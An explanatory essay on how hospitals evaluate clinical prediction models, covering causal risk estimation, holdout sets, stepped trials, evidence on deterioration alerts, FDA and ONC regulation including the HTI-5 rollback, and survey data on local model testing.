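van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide treatment should estimate the risk under each option, such as a patient's risk with a drug and without it. Adding the drug to an ordinary model as a predictor doesn't achieve this. They apply PREDICT, a model from New Zealand, to a 75-year-old smoker who takes blood pressure medication. Her predicted five-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 15%. Changing the input to "no medication" lowers it to 11%, but stopping the medication would not make her safer. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include.

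One way to correct for this is to weight patients by how unusual their treatment was. Suppose a treatment halves everyone's risk, but doctors give it mostly to severe cases:

| | Patients | Had the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 40 | 12 |
| Severe, untreated | 10 | 6 |
| Mild, treated | 10 | 1 |
| Mild, untreated | 40 | 8 |

The outcome occurred in 13 of the 50 treated patients (26%) and 14 of the 50 untreated ones (28%). This comparison makes the treatment seem almost useless because only 10 of the 50 severe cases went untreated. Each of those ten patients should count five times, to represent all 50 severe cases, and each of the 40 untreated mild cases should count 1.25 times. The outcome occurred in six of the untreated severe cases and eight of the untreated mild ones, so the estimated risk without treatment is (6 × 5 + 8 × 1.25) / 100, or 40%. The same calculation gives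 a risk of 20% with treatment.

The method works only if the record shows which cases were severe. If doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and didn't write it down, the estimate will be wrong and the error won't be visible in the data. The method also fails for patients whom doctors always treat. EuroSCORE is an extreme case. Its developers used data only from patients who had surgery, so it can't estimate how someone would do without an operation. Data from randomized trials avoid the first problem, but trials are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital sees.

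### Withholding scores from a random group

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a "holdout set", a random share of patients whose doctors don't see the model's score and so treat them as they would have without it. The hospital trains the next version of the model on these patients only.

The holdout set also helps to distinguish benefit from drift if the software still calculates those patients' scores without displaying them. In the opening example, suppose that 40 of every 100 holdout patients with a predicted risk of 40% develop an injury, compared with 20 of every 100 other patients with the same score. The model is still correct, and the alerts are working. If 20 of every 100 develop an injury in both groups, the risk has fallen for some other reason, and the hospital should recalibrate the model.

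One objection to a holdout set is that its patients lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that this harms only a few patients, whereas a badly updated model gives everyone wrong predictions. They show that, with a well-chosen holdout size, the total harm grows at most in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would mean at most about four times the total harm, or half as much per patient.

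A small hospital with 1,000 stays a month and a 5% rate of kidney injury would see only five injuries a month in a 10% holdout set, so it would need 20 months to collect the 100 injuries required for even a rough new intercept. The comparison with holdout patients may also weaken over time, because a doctor who has learned from the alerts which drugs to stop will probably stop them for holdout patients too.

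### Randomized and stepped trials

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which groups of staff, such as everyone on a ward, can see the model's predictions, then compare patients' outcomes between the groups. In a stepped trial, every ward starts without the model, and the wards switch to it in random order until all of them have it. The wards still waiting show how outcomes would have changed without the model.

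Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years. By the end, the hospital may be using a different version of the model. Results from one hospital may also not apply to another with different patients or staff. But simple before-and-after comparisons have a serious weakness, because outcomes can improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Deaths after heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland fell by about a third between 2001 and 2011, so almost any model that a hospital introduced in 2001 would have appeared to save lives.

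### Do alerts save lives?

NEJM Journal Watch describes a large, positive cluster-randomized trial of a warning system in 74 units of two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. The system applied machine learning to notes and charting as nurses entered them. In the units that used it, 0.55% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. Patients in the units with the system also had shorter stays.

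A reduction of about 40% is surprisingly large for an alert, and other hospitals may see a smaller one. NEJM Journal Watch adds that earlier systems based on physiological measurements had mixed results. The successful model probably relied partly on nurses' worries, so it would look weak if tested on predicting deterioration before staff suspect it. But it may have helped by passing those worries on to doctors.

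The other evidence is observational. Thomas Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied 23,132 high-risk patients at the 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. When a patient's Epic deterioration index reached the highest-risk category, the system automatically notified the rapid response team. After its introduction:

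- Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.
- The share of their stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.
- Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

The odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw death rates, but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore came from measured differences between the earlier and later patients, and unmeasured differences could account for more. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* reports that the hospital system had also introduced a sepsis alert and a review of patient deaths. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness and alerts. A senior author said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Xi (2026) rightly describes the result as an association in *Artificial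 intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a Stanford study of the same index, used a stronger observational design. It compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the alert, and the researchers found no sign that they differed in other recorded ways. Patients above the threshold had significantly fewer escalations in care. The study covered 9,938 patients, according to The Hospitalist. However, this kind of comparison applies only to patients near the threshold. Escalation is also an awkward measure of success because an alert can cause it, and in New Jersey more rapid response calls were part of the plan.

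An earlier automated warning score at Duke did not reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care, and it left staff tired of alarms, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute.

### Accuracy and benefit are separate questions

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of six early warning scores, including Epic's, at seven Yale hospitals. A study like this can help a hospital choose between scores, but it can't show whether patients do better with the most accurate score than with no score.

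A model's benefit also depends on when its prediction arrives and whether staff are free to act on it. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares readmission models on this basis. Some predict as soon as surgery ends and others only on the day of discharge, and staff can see only a limited number of patients each day. A less accurate model could prevent more readmissions if it gave staff several extra days to act.

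Accuracy still matters, since an alert that flags the wrong patients wastes staff time. But to find out whether its model helps, a hospital has to compare patients treated with and without it. This can cost less than a conventional trial because hospital groups often introduce a model one site at a time anyway. RWJBarnabas had ten hospitals left after its pilot, and randomizing the order in which they started using the model would have created a small stepped-wedge trial.

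## Who must check these models, and who does?

In the United States, no general federal rule requires a hospital to measure a prediction model's accuracy on its own patients before or after adopting it. Federal law puts duties mainly on the companies that make the software, and the government loosened them in 2026.

### When is a model a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Summaries by two law firms, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and by the training provider CITI Program describe the four conditions that exempt software has to meet:

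- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic and monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as patient data or accepted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't drive it.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

A published regression such as EuroSCORE probably qualifies, because a surgeon can see how much each risk factor adds and usually has time to think about it. A sepsis alert fits less well, because the nurse who receives it may have only minutes, and a score that adds up many decision trees has no simple explanation. The FDA's 2022 guidance lists software that warns staff of a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, as an example of a device.

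The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026. Critics had argued that the 2022 version added conditions that are not in the law, according to Covington. Under the new version, software can still fall under FDA oversight if its use is time-critical or it relies on unvalidated data, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley calls the updates incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. The next day, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

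A manufacturer whose model counts as a device may need a new FDA review when it changes the model, which discourages the updates that drift makes necessary. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which states the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A model exempt from device regulation needs no such plan, so its vendor can change it at any time.

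### The disclosure rule

Many prediction tools in hospital record software fall outside the FDA's review, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) in Nonalgorithmic, a newsletter on AI in medicine. Another federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has covered them by certifying record software, which hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programs. Certified products support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

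ONC's HTI-1 rule required vendors to meet new duties from December 31, 2024 (JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*). It covered any tool that used a relationship learned from training data to produce a prediction or recommendation, however low the risk (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). Vendors had to manage the risks of their tools and give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each tool they supplied. These included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it.

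A disclosure document could have helped a hospital choosing the first Epic sepsis model in 2018. It might have shown that the sepsis label came from billing records, but it would also have included Epic's own accuracy figures, which outside tests did not reproduce. A hospital can use disclosure to decide what to test, but the model still has to be tested.

### Why the government withdrew it

ONC proposed removing both duties in December 2025, in a package called HTI-5, and released the final rule, which removes the AI disclosures, on October 26, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, so vendors must meet the old duties until then. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule was milder than the proposal in other respects. For example, ONC had proposed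 dropping every privacy and security criterion but kept the basic ones.

ONC set out its reasons in the proposal (Federal Register (2025)):

- Vendors reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.
- In 2024 ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models. It now believes that the expected benefits are not appearing.
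- The rule applied to vendors of certified record software but not to other companies selling similar tools. ONC said it lacked the authority to treat them all alike.
- Vendors considered the duties costly and harmful to innovation, and a 2025 executive order told agencies to remove barriers to AI development.

The point about unequal treatment is the strongest. Under this rule, a hospital could demand a sepsis model's training history from its record vendor but not from a start-up selling a rival model. The evidence on use is much weaker. The attributes had been available for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, which is also too short a time to show that a ten-year forecast was wrong. And a hospital that reads a vendor's document and decides against a model has little reason to announce it.

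Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety, rather than bedside clinicians. A survey described by HIT Consultant lends this some support, as 41% of hospital leaders named a lack of vendor documents, such as model descriptions and drift reports, as an obstacle to auditing their AI. The article doesn't make clear how the surveyors chose respondents, so the figure is only a rough indication of demand.

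The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms. The government estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, breaks this down as $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. The total covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises 7 others, so it gives little indication of what the model disclosures cost.

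Only the federal rule against discrimination in health care still applies to exempt models. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. It doesn't set a standard for accuracy, so a hospital could comply while using a model that doubled every patient's predicted risk.

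### Europe and professional guidance

The European Union uses a broader definition. Under its medical device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an independent body before sale, even if a doctor can review its recommendations. Manufacturers must also keep collecting data on how their devices perform in use.

The EU's AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk. It adds requirements for training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and it gives hospitals duties, including monitoring the system and telling the provider about risks. When the Act was adopted in 2024, these rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

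In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued voluntary guidance for hospitals. It advised them to set up formal oversight of AI, ask vendors how they tested their tools, assess risks and bias, monitor the tools' performance once they are in use, and report safety problems confidentially. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends involving several disciplines in oversight from an early stage.

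### How many hospitals test their models?

The best evidence comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 responses in *Health Affairs*. MedTech Dive reported that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models connected to their electronic records, and that 61% of those had evaluated the models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) gives a lower figure of 44%, which matches the share that tested for bias.

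A federal analysis by ONC gives similar figures for 2023 and also covers 2024, when 71% of hospitals used such models. The percentages below are based only on the hospitals that used them.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested only some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested only some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
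| Monitored all or most models after introduction | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored only some or a few | Not asked | 20% |

The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, but those that tested covered more of their models. Detecting drift requires monitoring models after they are introduced, but 42% of hospitals with predictive models did not report doing this for most of theirs.

In 2024, 82% of hospitals reported testing at least a few models for accuracy and 15% didn't know, leaving about 3% that said they did no testing. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, a bad result would probably not reach the people who could switch a model off.

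The figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models, because about half of hospitals responded and they assessed themselves. The survey also doesn't establish what a test involved, so a hospital that calculated one AUROC from old records can give the same answer as one that ran a model silently for six months and checked its calibration. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, respondents could count tests on data from their "hospital or health system". A small hospital in a large chain can therefore answer yes even if most of the test patients were treated at other hospitals, and pooled results can hide errors at a single site.

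### Where the models come from, and who tests least

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models got some from the company that supplies their records system, 52% got some from other companies, and 50% had developed some themselves.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in the 2025 survey, including tools not connected to the electronic health record. Among those hospitals, 74% had models from their record vendor, 68% from other companies and 55% from their own staff. The 2025 survey worded its questions differently, so the change from 71% to 69% doesn't show a decline. Richwine and colleagues suspect that many "self-developed" tools are modified commercial ones.

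Larger and richer hospitals are more likely to use predictive models. In ONC's 2024 figures, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used them, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 96% among hospitals with at least 400 beds and 50% among critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote. It was 90% among customers of the leading electronic health record vendor and 50% among customers of other vendors.

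ONC found that hospitals were less likely to report testing models locally for accuracy and bias if they were small, rural, independent, government-owned or critical access, or if they did not use the leading vendor. These hospitals also have the fewest cases to test on.

Small hospitals can't safely rely on results from large ones either. Most published tests of Epic's second sepsis model come from big systems with research staff, such as those in Ann Arbor, Atlanta and Boston. A 25-bed hospital that sends its sickest patients elsewhere has a different mix of patients and probably a different laboratory schedule. Nobody has measured whether the model does better or worse there.

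### Dividing the work between vendor and hospital

Neither side can do all the checking, because each has information that the other lacks. The vendor knows how it built the model. The hospital knows its own codes, its patients' outcomes and what staff do when an alert appears. A workable division might look like this:

| Problem | What the vendor needs to supply | What the hospital needs to do |
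|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A list of inputs and when each must be available | Compare live scores with reconstructed ones |
| Differences between hospitals | The exact label, and test results for each site | Match local codes and test on its own patients |
| Drift | Notice of every change to the model | Compare predictions with outcomes |
| Alerts that change care | Software that can withhold scores from some patients or wards | Compare patients treated with and without the alerts |

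Checking a model is harder for a hospital when the vendor keeps the inputs secret, because the hospital can discover that the model fails without being able to find out why. It helped researchers studying the first Epic model to know that antibiotic orders were among its inputs. A vendor can also make an earlier validation useless by changing the model without notice.

Outside researchers can't run a model that its vendor doesn't release, so independent testing depends on customers that have researchers and are willing to publish. The 21st Century Cures Act gives these customers some protection. Under the Act, vendors of certified record software can't stop customers from discussing the software's usability, its security or their experience of using it, but they don't have to reveal a model's formula.

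Once HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing them into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. A hospital could also ask for advance notice of changes, a full export of past scores and the explicit right to publish its results. A large health system can probably insist on these terms, but a small independent hospital has much less bargaining power unless it buys jointly with others.
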